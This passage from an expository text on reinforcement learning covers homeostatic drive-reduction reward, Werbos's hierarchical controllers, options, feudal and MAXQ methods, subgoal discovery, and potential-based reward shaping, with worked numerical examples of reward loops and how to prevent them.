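The search experiments show how a reward function could arise, but they leave open what a real animal's looks like. The neuroscientists Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a formula. A body has to keep its temperature, blood sugar, water and other variables near certain levels, which physiologists call set points. Keramati and Gutkin defined an animal's *drive* as its distance from all its set points at once:

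D(H) = ( Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

H is the animal's internal state, hᵢ is the level of variable i, and h*ᵢ is the set point for that variable. The constants n and m control the shape of the function. If both are 2, drive is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an outcome is the drop in drive that it brings:

r = D(before) − D(after)

The idea goes back to Clark Hull, whose drive-reduction theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s.

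Suppose a mouse is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. With n = m = 2, its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. A meal of 3 units leaves only the thirst, so drive falls to 4 and the reward is 1. If the mouse drinks 4 units of water first, drive falls to 3 and the reward is 2. The same meal then reduces drive to 0, for a reward of 3. So food is worth more once the thirst is gone. Real animals behave similarly. Hunger, for example, suppresses sexual behaviour. A second meal of 3 units would take the mouse past its set point, and the reward would be −3.

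If n is larger than m, food is worth more to a hungrier mouse, and the mouse is cautious, like the diner who took the sure hamburger. Take a single need with n = 4 and m = 2, so that drive is the square of the shortfall. One unit of food is worth 16 − 9 = 7 to a mouse that is 4 units short, but only 4 − 1 = 3 to a mouse that is 2 units short. For the mouse that is 4 units short, two units of food are worth 16 − 4 = 12, so a coin flip between two units and nothing is worth 6 on average. The mouse prefers one unit for certain, which is worth 7.

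There is an obvious worry about rewarding relief, which is that an animal could get more of it by first making itself hungrier. Keramati and Gutkin proved that this doesn't pay if the animal discounts the future. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step, on a path that ends at the set point. Then

total discounted reward = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

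= D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀. The last bracket is the discounted total of its later deviations from the set point, and 1 − γ is positive. So the path with the most reward is the path with the least total deviation.

The mouse's two choices show this when γ = 0.9. Drinking first reduces the mouse's drive from 5 to 3 and then to 0, which is worth 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7. Eating first reduces it from 5 to 4 and then to 0, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. If γ were 1, both choices would be worth 5, and so would a path on which the mouse nearly starved before it ate.

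Keramati and Gutkin concluded that animals need to discount the future to stay healthy. That conclusion depends on treating reward as the *change* in drive. If U were drive with its sign reversed, the mouse would lose 3 by drinking first and 4 by eating first, so it would make the right choice without discounting.

### How well does it fit animals?

The theory explains some behaviour that Hull's could not. Ethanol lowers a rat's body temperature. In a 1980 experiment that Keramati and Gutkin cite, rats received a signal before each daily injection of ethanol, and over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Under Hull's theory they had no reason to do this, since a rat at its normal temperature has no drive to reduce. But a learner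 that takes future drive into account will accept a small deviation to avoid a larger one, and Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to do so.

Fever may work in a similar way. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that a higher temperature is itself a deviation, but it helps the body fight infection and so can reduce total deviation.

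A second experiment separated the reward of drinking from its effect on the body. Thirsty animals could peck a key for water. Those that received the water by mouth learned to peck it, but those that received the same amount directly into the stomach did not. Yet the point at which animals stopped working for water depended only on the total amount, whichever way it arrived. Keramati and Gutkin's explanation is that the brain calculates reward from an estimate, based on taste, of how much a drink will help. The body's state depends on the water itself. (Taste is not the only source of learning, though. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them.)

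This suggests a different explanation for why an animal drinks saccharin. Perhaps sweetness is not part of U, and the animal overestimates how much a sweet drink will relieve its hunger. As with the miser's money, we should be able to tell the two explanations apart after the animal has had long experience, because it can correct a wrong estimate but not its U.

To explain why animals overeat rich food, Keramati and Gutkin added a fixed bonus for tastiness, regardless of need, which made their simulated animals settle above the set point. The bonus improves the fit, but it means reward is no longer just the relief of need. The researchers accepted other limits of the theory. Survival is itself a means to reproduction, and some parents sacrifice themselves for their young. The theory also did not cover rewards without a known set point, such as company or novelty.

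Researchers have since found more direct evidence that an animal's needs change how rewarding things are to it. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) trained 11 mice to fetch food after one tone and water after another. They recorded from dopamine neurons, midbrain cells whose bursts of activity many researchers interpret as a teaching signal. On a standardised scale, the average response in hungry mice peaked at 7.6 for the food tone and 4.6 for the water tone. In thirsty mice, it peaked at 8.4 for the water tone and 4.4 for the food tone. Most of the individual neurons responded to both tones.

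They then gave fully fed mice a drug that switched on AgRP neurons, hypothalamic cells that normally become active when an animal is short of food. The response to the food tone rose from 2.4 to 6.1, while the response to the water tone did not change significantly. The mice also completed 65 per cent of the food trials, up from 22 per cent. Since these mice were not short of food, their dopamine response must depend on the brain's signal of need rather than on the need itself. We would expect this if fixed circuits supply U by measuring a few simple variables.

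However, Mamaligas and colleagues did not test whether reward is the *reduction* of drive. Their results would look the same if hunger multiplied the value of food. Keramati and Gutkin had suggested a way to distinguish these explanations. If reward is drive reduction, a portion large enough to overshoot the set point should be worth less than a smaller one, whereas a larger portion is always worth more if hunger is a multiplier.

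The theory may also apply to social contact. Yoshida and colleagues highlight a 2025 study that identified a hypothalamic circuit for "social homeostasis", which seems to keep the amount of contact in balance. At least one social reward would then have a set point, which fits Werbos's view that the Primary Motivational System has a social part.

### Goals as set points

People are plausibly born with set points for hunger and thirst, but not for becoming a lawyer. Juechems and Summerfield proposed that people also form set points for things like financial stability, moral worth and professional status, and that value is progress towards these set points. In their example, a student choosing a career would need far too much computation to compare the total reward of every possible future, so she decides to become a lawyer. She then judges whether to study or go out with friends by which brings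 her closer to that goal.

Some of the evidence comes from taxi drivers, who tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even when there are plenty of customers. A driver who wanted as much money as possible for each hour of work would stay out longer on good days.

Juechems and Summerfield also describe an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. The larger the imbalance, the more likely people were to pick the scarcer animal, and activity in part of the frontal lobe tracked how far each choice restored the balance. But the pay rule made balance profitable, so someone who only wanted money would have made much the same choices. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that converting both animals into money limits what the experiment can show.

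The proposal also needs an account of where the goals come from. It is circular to say that the student chose law for its rewards if rewards are progress towards goals. Juechems and Summerfield suggested that people may build complex goals out of simpler needs, or pick them up from friends and advertising, but admitted they did not know.

The answer determines whether the student's goal is part of her U. If becoming a lawyer matters to her only because it serves needs she already had, it is a subgoal. If she has come to value it for its own sake, she has added it to her U. Werbos's learner cannot add to its U, but a person doing so would fit the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman's argument that agents make their own objectives.

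## How does a controller form subgoals?

Even a controller with a fixed utility function has a practical reason to form subgoals, because each sweep through the states carries value back only one step, as in the ladder example. Werbos called this the "foresight horizon problem" and pointed out that a step might last only a quarter of a second. If fetching the ladder takes five minutes, that is 1,200 steps, so the controller needs about 1,200 sweeps before the fruit affects what it does at the start.

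### Looking further ahead

Suppose the policy stays fixed. Let U be a list of the utility of every state, and let M be a table of transition probabilities. The entry in row i and column j of M is the probability of moving from state i to state j in one step, multiplied by the discount factor. Then MU is the discounted utility that the agent can expect one step from now, M²U is the same for two steps from now, and J is the sum of them all:

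J = U + MU + M²U + M³U + …

If a controller starts with U as its estimate of J, then after n sweeps the estimate includes the terms up to MⁿU. Events more than n steps ahead don't affect the estimate.

There is a much faster way to add up the terms:

(I + M⁴)(I + M²)(I + M) = I + M + M² + … + M⁷

Here I is the identity table, which leaves a list unchanged. Multiplying the last two brackets gives I + M + M² + M³, and the first bracket adds the same four terms shifted four steps into the future. Each further bracket doubles the number of terms. Eleven brackets reach 2,047 steps ahead, more than enough for the trip to the shed.

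Calculating M², M⁴ and the higher powers takes a lot of computation. Most entries in M are zero, because an agent can reach only a few states in one step. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, where the woman can stay put or move to a neighbouring square, M has fewer than 50,000 nonzero entries. But she can get from any square to any other in a few hundred steps, so all 100 million entries in a high power of M are nonzero. The powers also hold for only one policy, so the controller has to recalculate them whenever its policy changes. Werbos found it hard to imagine how a brain could do these calculations.

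### Blocks and exits

Werbos's alternative was to divide the states into blocks, such as all the states in which the woman is inside the shed. For any state i in a block,

J(i) = J₀(i) + Σⱼ K(i, j) J(j)

J₀(i) is the discounted utility that the agent expects to earn before it leaves the block. The sum covers the states j just outside the block, and K(i, j) is the probability that the agent exits at j, discounted for the time it takes to get there. So the value of being at i is the utility the agent expects to earn inside the block plus the expected value of the state where it exits, both discounted.

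Suppose the woman is two steps from leaving the shed, and the effort of getting out contributes −0.5 to her J. She heads for the front door, which leads to the fruit and is worth 10. One time in five the door sticks and she has to use the back door, which leads only to the berries and is worth 5. Her J is then −0.5 + 0.81 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) = 6.79.

The controller can learn J₀ and K from what happens inside the shed, without knowing anything about the garden. It can then compute the entrance's value from the exits' values in a single calculation, however many steps lie between them. If the fruit turns out half rotten and the front door is worth only 2, the same J₀ and K give a new J of about 1.6.

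This works only while her behaviour in the shed stays the same. When the fruit is half rotten, she should head for the back door, which changes K. The best way to act inside a block depends on the value of its exits, so the block is not fully independent of what lies outside it.

If an agent typically spends ten steps in a block, one layer of blocks extends its foresight tenfold, and grouping those into larger blocks of ten extends it a hundredfold. In *A 3-Brain Architecture for Brain-Like Intelligence*, a detailed version of the design taken from a 1997 patent application, Werbos guessed that seven or eight levels would be enough to match a mammal.

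### Decision blocks and goal images

A shed is only a region that the woman passes through, whereas Werbos's more ambitious design uses *decision blocks*, which are courses of action such as "carry the ladder to the tree". When one block ends, the controller takes each block it could start next and adds the utility expected during that block to the discounted value of its exits. It then picks the block with the highest total. This is the Bellman equation applied to whole tasks instead of single actions. A high-level block works by choosing lower-level blocks, and only one block is active at each level.

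The block for carrying the ladder needs a value for each of its possible exits, but there are far too many to list, because the ladder could end up at any angle, against any branch. So the design compresses the list into a "goal object" made of two vectors and two single numbers, which together give a quadratic score for any state. One vector describes a desired state, and the other gives the weight of each feature. A block for climbing might pass back a state in which the ladder leans firmly below the fruit, with a high weight on the position of its feet and almost none on the colour of the sky. The carrying block then tries to bring about that state. It also receives information about the goal of the larger task it belongs to.

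An explicit subgoal in this design is therefore a rough summary of J that one part of the controller can pass to another. The summary leaves things out. For example, someone walking to a place may also want to stay dry, and an image of the destination doesn't include that. Werbos kept a learned critic in each block alongside the goal image because he thought a system using goals alone would be too rigid.

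Small improvements can refine a push on a ladder, but they can't lead from one task to another, just as a stone in the board game Go can't go halfway between two good points. Each decision block therefore has a network that proposes options at random, favoring better ones. A "temperature" setting controls how strongly it favors them. If fetching the ladder is worth 8.1 and eating the berries 5, the ladder is about 22 times as likely to be proposed at a temperature of 1, but only about 1.4 times as likely at a temperature of 10. The block can also test proposals in simulation with its internal model. While the woman carries out one long task, the controller can consider many possible next ones.

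The 1997 papers gave equations for all this but no tests of the complete design. In his 2006 chapter, Werbos wrote that later work on decisions across several time scales had not progressed as much as he had hoped.

### A fast controller below a slow one

A controller can also direct its lower levels without giving them explicit goals. Good foresight needs networks that take many cycles to reach an answer, and Werbos noted that the mammalian cerebral cortex takes in new input only about 4 to 8 times a second. Smooth muscle control needs 100 to 200 updates a second. He therefore proposed two complete learning controllers, each with its own critic: a slow upper one and a fast lower one that runs about 25 cycles for each upper cycle.

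The upper controller supplies most of the lower controller's utility:

U(lower) = change in the upper J over the step + local terms

Suppose the woman is carrying the ladder, and one stride raises the upper J from 9.0 to 9.1. If the local terms include a penalty of 0.03 for a jerky movement, the lower controller gets a utility of 0.07. It can learn to carry the ladder well without any representation of fruit, because the upper J already includes the fruit's value. For the same reason, an error in the upper J causes an error in the lower controller's objective.

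Werbos compared the upper and lower controllers to a coach and a football player. The player has faster reflexes but has to go where the coach sends him. In the 3-brain design, the two controllers also share control of the muscles. The upper controller's latest command stays in force, and the lower controller adds quick corrections to it.

Werbos cited computer tests by Danil Prokhorov in which fast controllers of this kind worked well by certain measures. He also cited results from Frank Lewis's group showing that similar designs are stable when they receive their values from outside. This evidence supports the lower half of the arrangement more than the idea that a brain uses both halves.

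### Options

Reinforcement learning has a similar but simpler idea, the *option*, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) defined in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* as a course of action with three parts: the states in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a condition for stopping. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a problem with states, actions and rewards.) An option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open. A single action is an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose between actions and longer options in the same way.

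To plan with an option, the agent needs to predict the discounted reward it will collect while the option runs, and the discounted probability of stopping in each state. These correspond to J₀ and K in Werbos's equation, so planning with options also carries value across many steps at once.

Sutton and colleagues illustrated this with a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, where each movement went in the intended direction only two-thirds of the time. They gave the agent eight options, two for each room, each leading to one of the room's doorways. When the goal was a doorway, planning with single movements spread accurate values outwards by one square per sweep, while planning with the doorway options gave every state an accurate value after two sweeps.

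A doorway was an unusually convenient goal because some of the options already led there. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent needed single movements as well as the doorway options to reach it, and the first two sweeps were as slow as before. Once the values reached a doorway, they spread room by room, and by the fourth sweep they were nearly right everywhere. With single movements alone, the values would by then have reached only the states within three steps of the goal.

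The agent also reached both goals much sooner when it had to learn by trial and error, even on its first attempt. But for the goal in the middle of a room, an agent restricted to the doorway options did worse in the long run than one that could also use single movements. Extra options can even slow planning down, for example when the initial estimates of value are too optimistic. The choice of options therefore matters, and in these experiments the researchers made it. (Sutton and colleagues also let an agent interrupt an option when something better came up.)

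### Managers and sub-managers

An option may come with a ready-made policy, but if the agent has to learn how to reach a subgoal, it needs some signal of success. The utility of the whole task may arrive much too late to serve as that signal. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1992) solved this with a hierarchy of managers. Each manager sets tasks for the sub-managers below it and rewards them for completing them. A sub-manager doesn't need to understand a command at first, because it learns what the command means from the rewards that follow.

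*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* includes a rule called "reward hiding", under which a manager must reward obedience "whether or not this satisfies the commands of the super-managers". Suppose a manager orders a sub-manager to bring a ladder for picking fruit, and the wind then blows the fruit down. The sub-manager still gets its reward for bringing the ladder. This is a *pseudo-reward*, an internal reward that is given for reaching a subgoal and does not count as utility. It lets the sub-manager learn to fetch ladders even when one turns out not to be needed, and leaves the manager to learn when to order one.

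Dayan and Hinton's feudal system explored a simple maze more efficiently than Q-learning, a standard non-hierarchical method that learns the value of each action in each state. But the feudal method suited only a particular kind of problem, and Dietterich noted in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* that it does not settle on any well-defined best policy.

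Many later systems use the same division of labour. *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2024) studies one type, in which an upper level sets a new subgoal after a fixed number of steps and receives the reward for the whole task. The lower level receives a pseudo-reward that increases as it gets closer to the subgoal.

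They found two ways this can go wrong. If the upper level adapts too much to what the lower level can already do, it sets subgoals that are too easy, and the agent stays near its starting point. If it ignores the lower level's limits, it sets subgoals the lower level can't reach, and the lower level learns very little from repeated failure.

Luo and colleagues addressed this by measuring what fraction of the initial distance to a subgoal remains at the end of each attempt. An attempt that starts 10 units away and ends 3 units away scores 0.3, which is better than the 0.4 for an attempt that starts 5 away and ends 2 away. Both levels are rewarded for low scores, so the upper level learns to set reachable subgoals and the lower level learns to reach them. They reported better results than earlier hierarchical methods on simulated mazes and robot-arm tasks.

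### The value of a taxi ride

Dietterich's MAXQ method expresses the value of a whole task as a sum of terms from its subtasks. His example is a taxi on a grid of 5 by 5 squares. A passenger waits at one of four marked places and wants to go to one of them. Every action has a reward of −1, and delivering the passenger has a reward of 20. There are 500 states, since the taxi can be on any of 25 squares, the passenger can be at any of the four places or in the taxi, and there are four destinations.

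The programmer divides the job into subtasks. The top-level task, *Root*, consists of *Get*, which is driving to the passenger and picking them up, and *Put*, which is driving to the destination and dropping them off. Both use a third subtask, *Navigate*, which drives the taxi to a given place by moving north, south, east or west.

MAXQ splits the value of doing a subtask a, as part of a larger task i, into two parts:

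Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here s is the current state. V(a, s) is the reward expected while doing a. C(i, s, a), which Dietterich called the "completion function", is the reward expected from the end of a until i is complete. V(a, s) can be split in the same way, and so on down to a single action.

Say the taxi is one square south of the passenger, and the destination is seven moves from the pickup point. The best plan takes one move, a pickup, seven moves and a drop-off. That is ten actions for a fare of 20, so the state is worth 10. MAXQ reaches the same total from four terms:

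| Level | What the term covers | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | Moving north | −1 |
| Navigate | Anything left of the drive to the passenger | 0 |
| Get | Picking up the passenger | −1 |
| Root | Delivering the passenger (20 − 8) | 12 |
| **Total** | | **10** |

If the fare rose to 30, the last term would become 22 and the other three would stay the same, so the taxi would not have to relearn how to reach the passenger.

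The split also means that each subtask can use only the part of the state relevant to it. Navigate depends only on the taxi's square and its destination, which gives 100 combinations instead of the full 500 states. Get and Put can both use the same learned Navigate policy. In Dietterich's experiments, MAXQ learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning when the subtasks left out irrelevant details.

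During learning, Dietterich typically gave a subtask a pseudo-reward of 0 for ending in a goal state and a penalty such as −100 for ending anywhere else. These pseudo-rewards influence which policy the subtask learns, but the value of the whole task is the sum of only the real costs and the fare. A subtask can therefore learn a policy that works well for the subtask itself but is bad for the whole task.

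### Finding subgoals without being told

In the taxi and four-room examples, a person chose the subgoals. An agent that has to find its own can start with the structure of its surroundings. A doorway between two rooms is a *bottleneck*, a state that connects two regions that are each well connected internally but otherwise poorly connected to each other. If each room has 25 squares, there are 625 pairs with one square in each room, and every route between the squares in a pair goes through the doorway. An agent that knows how to reach the doorway can therefore already complete part of each of those journeys.

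Researchers have also looked for states that an agent visits often on successful attempts but not on failed ones, and for states where an important variable changes, such as whether a door is locked. These methods depend on the agent's experience. An agent that has never left the first room can't tell that the doorway leads anywhere, and one that has never succeeded can't compare successful attempts with failed ones.

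Werbos proposed building new blocks out of old ones. If the controller often uses two decision blocks one after the other, it can merge them into a larger block while keeping the originals. It deletes blocks that it rarely uses. It can also revise a block's boundaries by adding exits that turn out to be common and important.

Neural networks made it possible to learn the space of goals as well. In some later feudal systems, a network compresses observations into a list of numbers, the manager chooses a direction in the space of those numbers, and the worker earns pseudo-reward for moving in that direction. The multi-level planner that Liu and colleagues examined in 2026 also sets its subgoals in a learned space. A learned space lets the upper level set subgoals that no programmer has named, but the space doesn't determine which of them are worth reaching or how long to pursue each one.

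Another approach learns complete options by adjusting them to increase reward, but the options often become useless. For example, an option may last only one step or take over the whole task. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues tried to find subgoals inside a network that had learned only to predict actions. An *autoregressive* model produces a sequence one item at a time, basing each item on the earlier ones, as a language model does with text.

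They trained such models on recordings of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. Some agents moved around a grid, while others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for the subgoals. Even so, a simple classifier could use the grid model's internal activity to identify the location an agent was heading for. The classifier improved as the recording gave more evidence of the agent's destination.

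The researchers then tested whether they could use this internal activity to control behaviour. They trained one small linear controller for each subgoal to alter the activity near the middle of the network, where the controllers worked best. Switching on the controllers in the right order solved new tasks with a high success rate, including tasks with longer sequences than any in the training data.

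Up to that point, the researchers had told the controllers what the subgoals were. They next trained a second network, a "metacontroller", to generate controllers without any labels. At each step it uses the rule

new code = β × proposed code + (1 − β) × old code

The code determines which controller is active. The current controller continues while β, a number between 0 and 1, is close to 0, and a new one takes over when β is close to 1. During this training the metacontroller had access to the whole recording, including later events. It learned to keep β near 0 most of the time and to switch almost exactly when the expert agent changed subgoal, although it was not given the locations of those changes.

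Kobayashi and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on harder tasks, giving a single reward only if the agent visited every location in the right order. When the original model chose actions one at a time, it succeeded about once in a million attempts, so standard reinforcement learning had almost nothing to learn from. Their method instead chose controller codes and kept each one until the next switch, which greatly reduced the number of possibilities to search. For example, if a task required four subgoals in the right order, each chosen from eight options, random choices would succeed once in 4,096 attempts. The method reached a high success rate, while the alternatives they tested, including an earlier method for discovering subtasks, failed to learn within a million episodes.

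The metacontroller found useful subgoals only when the researchers kept the original model fixed. When they trained the two together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that learning to predict actions had already organised the model's internal activity around subgoals, and that training both networks together lost this organisation. They suggested that action prediction could help with breaking a task into subgoals, a problem LeCun's design had left open.

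The researchers cautioned that their tasks were simple and controlled. The recordings also helped, because they came from agents that were already pursuing subgoals, and the harder tasks combined the same subgoals in new orders. The metacontroller recovered subgoals from the experts' behaviour, which is easier than working out useful ones without demonstrations.

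## When does pursuing a subgoal serve the overall utility?

An agent can do every subtask perfectly and still do badly at the whole task. Dietterich illustrated this with a robot that starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one. It can move north, south or east, and every move has a reward of −1. Two doors lead into the right room. The goal is 2 moves from the upper exit and 6 from the lower one, so their true J values are −2 and −6.

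The programmer divides the job into leaving the left room and then getting to the goal. The pseudo-reward for leaving is 0 at both exits, so the robot learns to use the nearer one. Suppose the lower exit is 2 moves away and the upper exit is 3. The robot takes the shortest route out of the room, then the shortest route from the lower exit to the goal. This takes 8 moves in total, although it could have reached the goal in 5 by using the upper exit.

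Dietterich called a policy like this *recursively optimal*, meaning that the policy for each subtask is the best one by that subtask's own rewards, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the highest total reward of all the policies that the hierarchy allows. The robot's hierarchy allows it to leave by the upper door, so its policy is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. (Even a hierarchically optimal policy can fall short of the best possible one, if the programmer's choice of subtasks rules that one out.)

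Setting each exit's pseudo-reward to its true value, −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower, corrects the policy. Leaving by the upper door then scores −3 − 2 = −5, and leaving by the lower door scores −2 − 6 = −8. The robot now uses the upper door unless the lower one is more than 4 moves nearer.

But to supply those numbers, the programmer has to know how the rest of the task will go. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin (1995) that starts with guesses, solves the subtasks, corrects the guesses and repeats. It eventually reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but it can take as long as solving the undivided problem. Dietterich settled for recursive optimality because it lets an agent learn a subtask without knowing what the subtask is for. The agent can then reuse the subtask in several places, as the taxi does with Navigate.

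A careless definition can keep the robot from ever reaching the goal, which is much worse than adding a few moves. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer counts the second subtask as complete when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the right room, since the first subtask also ends when the robot leaves a room. A robot that has just come through a door is usually nearer to that door than to the goal, so the quickest way to complete the second subtask is to go back out. The first subtask then starts again, and the robot goes back and forth forever. The programmer can fix this by counting only reaching the goal as success. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make in his own experiments.

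### Bonuses for progress

Rewarding an agent for progress can also trap it in a loop. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to learn to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and could ride back without being penalised.

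The same thing can happen with the ladder. Suppose someone tries to help the hungry woman learn by giving her a bonus of 3 whenever she picks it up. With γ = 0.9, fetching the ladder once and eating the fruit is now worth 3 + 8.1 = 11.1. But she can also pick the ladder up, drop it, and pick it up again, which earns the bonus on every second step:

3 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.81² × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.81) = 15.8

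The best policy under the new rewards is to stay in the shed forever and never eat.

A bonus below 1.9 would remove the loop, because fetching the ladder once and eating would be worth more than endlessly picking it up and dropping it. But even a small bonus can change her choice between the ladder and the berries. If the fruit is worth only 6, fetching the ladder is worth 4.86 and the berries are worth 5, so she should eat the berries. A bonus of 0.5 raises the value of fetching the ladder to 5.36, so she wrongly fetches the ladder. Giving the bonus only once would not prevent this. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise notes that one-time bonuses for reaching milestones can still change the route an agent prefers, even though the agent can't collect them repeatedly.

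### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids these problems. The designer chooses a function Φ (phi) that gives every state a score, called its *potential*. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

So the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Ng and colleagues proved that this bonus never changes which policies are best, whatever Φ is. They also proved that no other form of bonus is safe in every environment. A different bonus may be harmless in a particular case, as a small one is in the ladder example when the fruit is worth 10, but the designer has to know enough about the environment to be sure.

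The first half of the theorem follows from adding up the bonuses along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. Everything in the middle cancels, which leaves

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks towards 0. If the task ends, the designer sets Φ to 0 in the final state. Either way, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. So every policy's total from that state changes by the same amount, and the ranking of the policies stays the same. When outcomes are uncertain, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀) on each possible path, and therefore also on average.

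The woman gets a bonus of 3 for picking up the ladder if Φ is 3.33 when she is holding it in the shed and 0 everywhere else. Picking it up earns 0.9 × 3.33 = 3, and dropping it costs 3.33. The loss comes one step later, so its discounted value is 0.9 × 3.33 = 3, and the loop earns nothing. If she carries the ladder to the tree instead, she also loses 3.33 one step later, so the whole plan is worth 3 − 3 + 8.1 = 8.1, the same as without the bonus.

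Setting Φ to 0 at the end matters when a task can end in more than one way. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. At γ = 0.9, the agent gets 900 for choosing the first and 109 for the second, so it prefers the worse ending. The same problem arises when a designer stops each training run after a fixed number of steps, because the state where a run stops counts as its ending.

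### Using J as the potential

The potential of 3.33 is safe but not very helpful, because it penalises the woman for taking the ladder to the tree. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that learning becomes easy if Φ is the true J. In the ladder example, J is 8.1 at the start, 9 with the ladder in hand, 10 at the tree and 0 after the meal.

| Step | Utility | Bonus when Φ = J | Total |
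|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the ladder | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 | 0 |
| Eat the berries instead | 5 | 0 − 8.1 = −8.1 | −3.1 |
| Carry the ladder to the tree | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| Drop the ladder instead | 0 | 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71 | −1.71 |
| Eat the fruit | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

Every correct step has a total of 0, and every mistake has an immediate penalty equal to the value it loses. An agent with no foresight could choose correctly using these totals, which are the prediction errors that train the actor in an actor-critic system.

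A designer who doesn't know J can build a rough version of it from subgoals. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, an agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. One of their potentials assumed the flags divided the trip into five equal parts. If the trip takes about 40 steps, with a penalty of 1 per step, each flag raises Φ by 8. The flags then guide the agent's learning without becoming worth collecting for their own sake.

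### Paying a lower level by the change in J

In Werbos's two-level controller, the lower level's reward is the change in the upper level's J, plus some local terms. If the steps are short enough to ignore discounting, the change in J is a shaping bonus with J as the potential. Over a whole job, these bonuses add up to J(end) − J(start), so the lower level can't increase this total by taking a roundabout route.

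This sum leaves out any utility the agent gains along the way. When the woman eats the fruit, J falls from 10 to 0 because the meal is no longer in her future. A lower level that received only the change in J would lose 10 by eating, so it would learn to stand under the tree with the ladder and not pick the fruit. Adding the meal's utility of 10 brings the total for eating to 0, as in the table. The local terms in Werbos's formula must therefore include the utility of each step.

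The example of the robot in two rooms shows how the two parts add up. At its starting point, 3 moves from the upper door, J is −5. Leaving by the upper door raises J from −5 to −2, a gain of 3, and the three moves subtract 3, for a total of 0. Leaving by the lower door lowers J from −5 to −6, and the two moves subtract another 2, for a total of −3. The totals differ by 3 because the whole journey takes 3 more moves through the lower door.

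Here J must not be set to 0 at the end of the subtask, because the value of that ending has to account for what comes afterwards. The end of a whole task is different, since a nonzero potential there can make the agent prefer a worse ending.

In practice, a controller has only an estimate of J. Errors in the estimate for a subtask's intermediate states cancel out, but an error for its final state does not. Suppose the robot's controller estimates J at the lower exit as −1 instead of −6. Leaving that way then seems worth 4 − 2 = 2, which is better than the 0 for the upper door, so the robot takes the long way round again. Rewarding the lower level by the change in J prevents it from gaining reward by going in circles, but can't correct a mistake about where it should end up.

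### What the theorem does not promise

For a whole task with the right ending, even a very bad Φ leaves the best policy unchanged, but the agent may take much longer to find it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained why by comparing a learner that receives shaping bonuses with one that receives none but adds Φ to its initial value estimates. Given the same experience, both make the same corrections to their estimates, and under most common rules for choosing actions they also behave the same way. Shaping therefore amounts to giving the learner a first guess at J, and a bad guess takes time to unlearn. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad Φ can slow learning without limit by steering the agent away from the states it needs to explore.

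Even a sensible potential can mislead an agent early in training. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal. At γ = 0.9, an agent that stands still 10 units away gets a bonus of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 on every step. The theorem guarantees that shaping won't make standing still the best policy if it wasn't already, but an agent that has never reached the goal has only these bonuses to learn from. Adding 10 to Φ in every state before the end would reduce this bonus to 0. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that such a constant shift can make shaping more effective, and that the benefit also depends on the agent's initial estimates and the task's own rewards.

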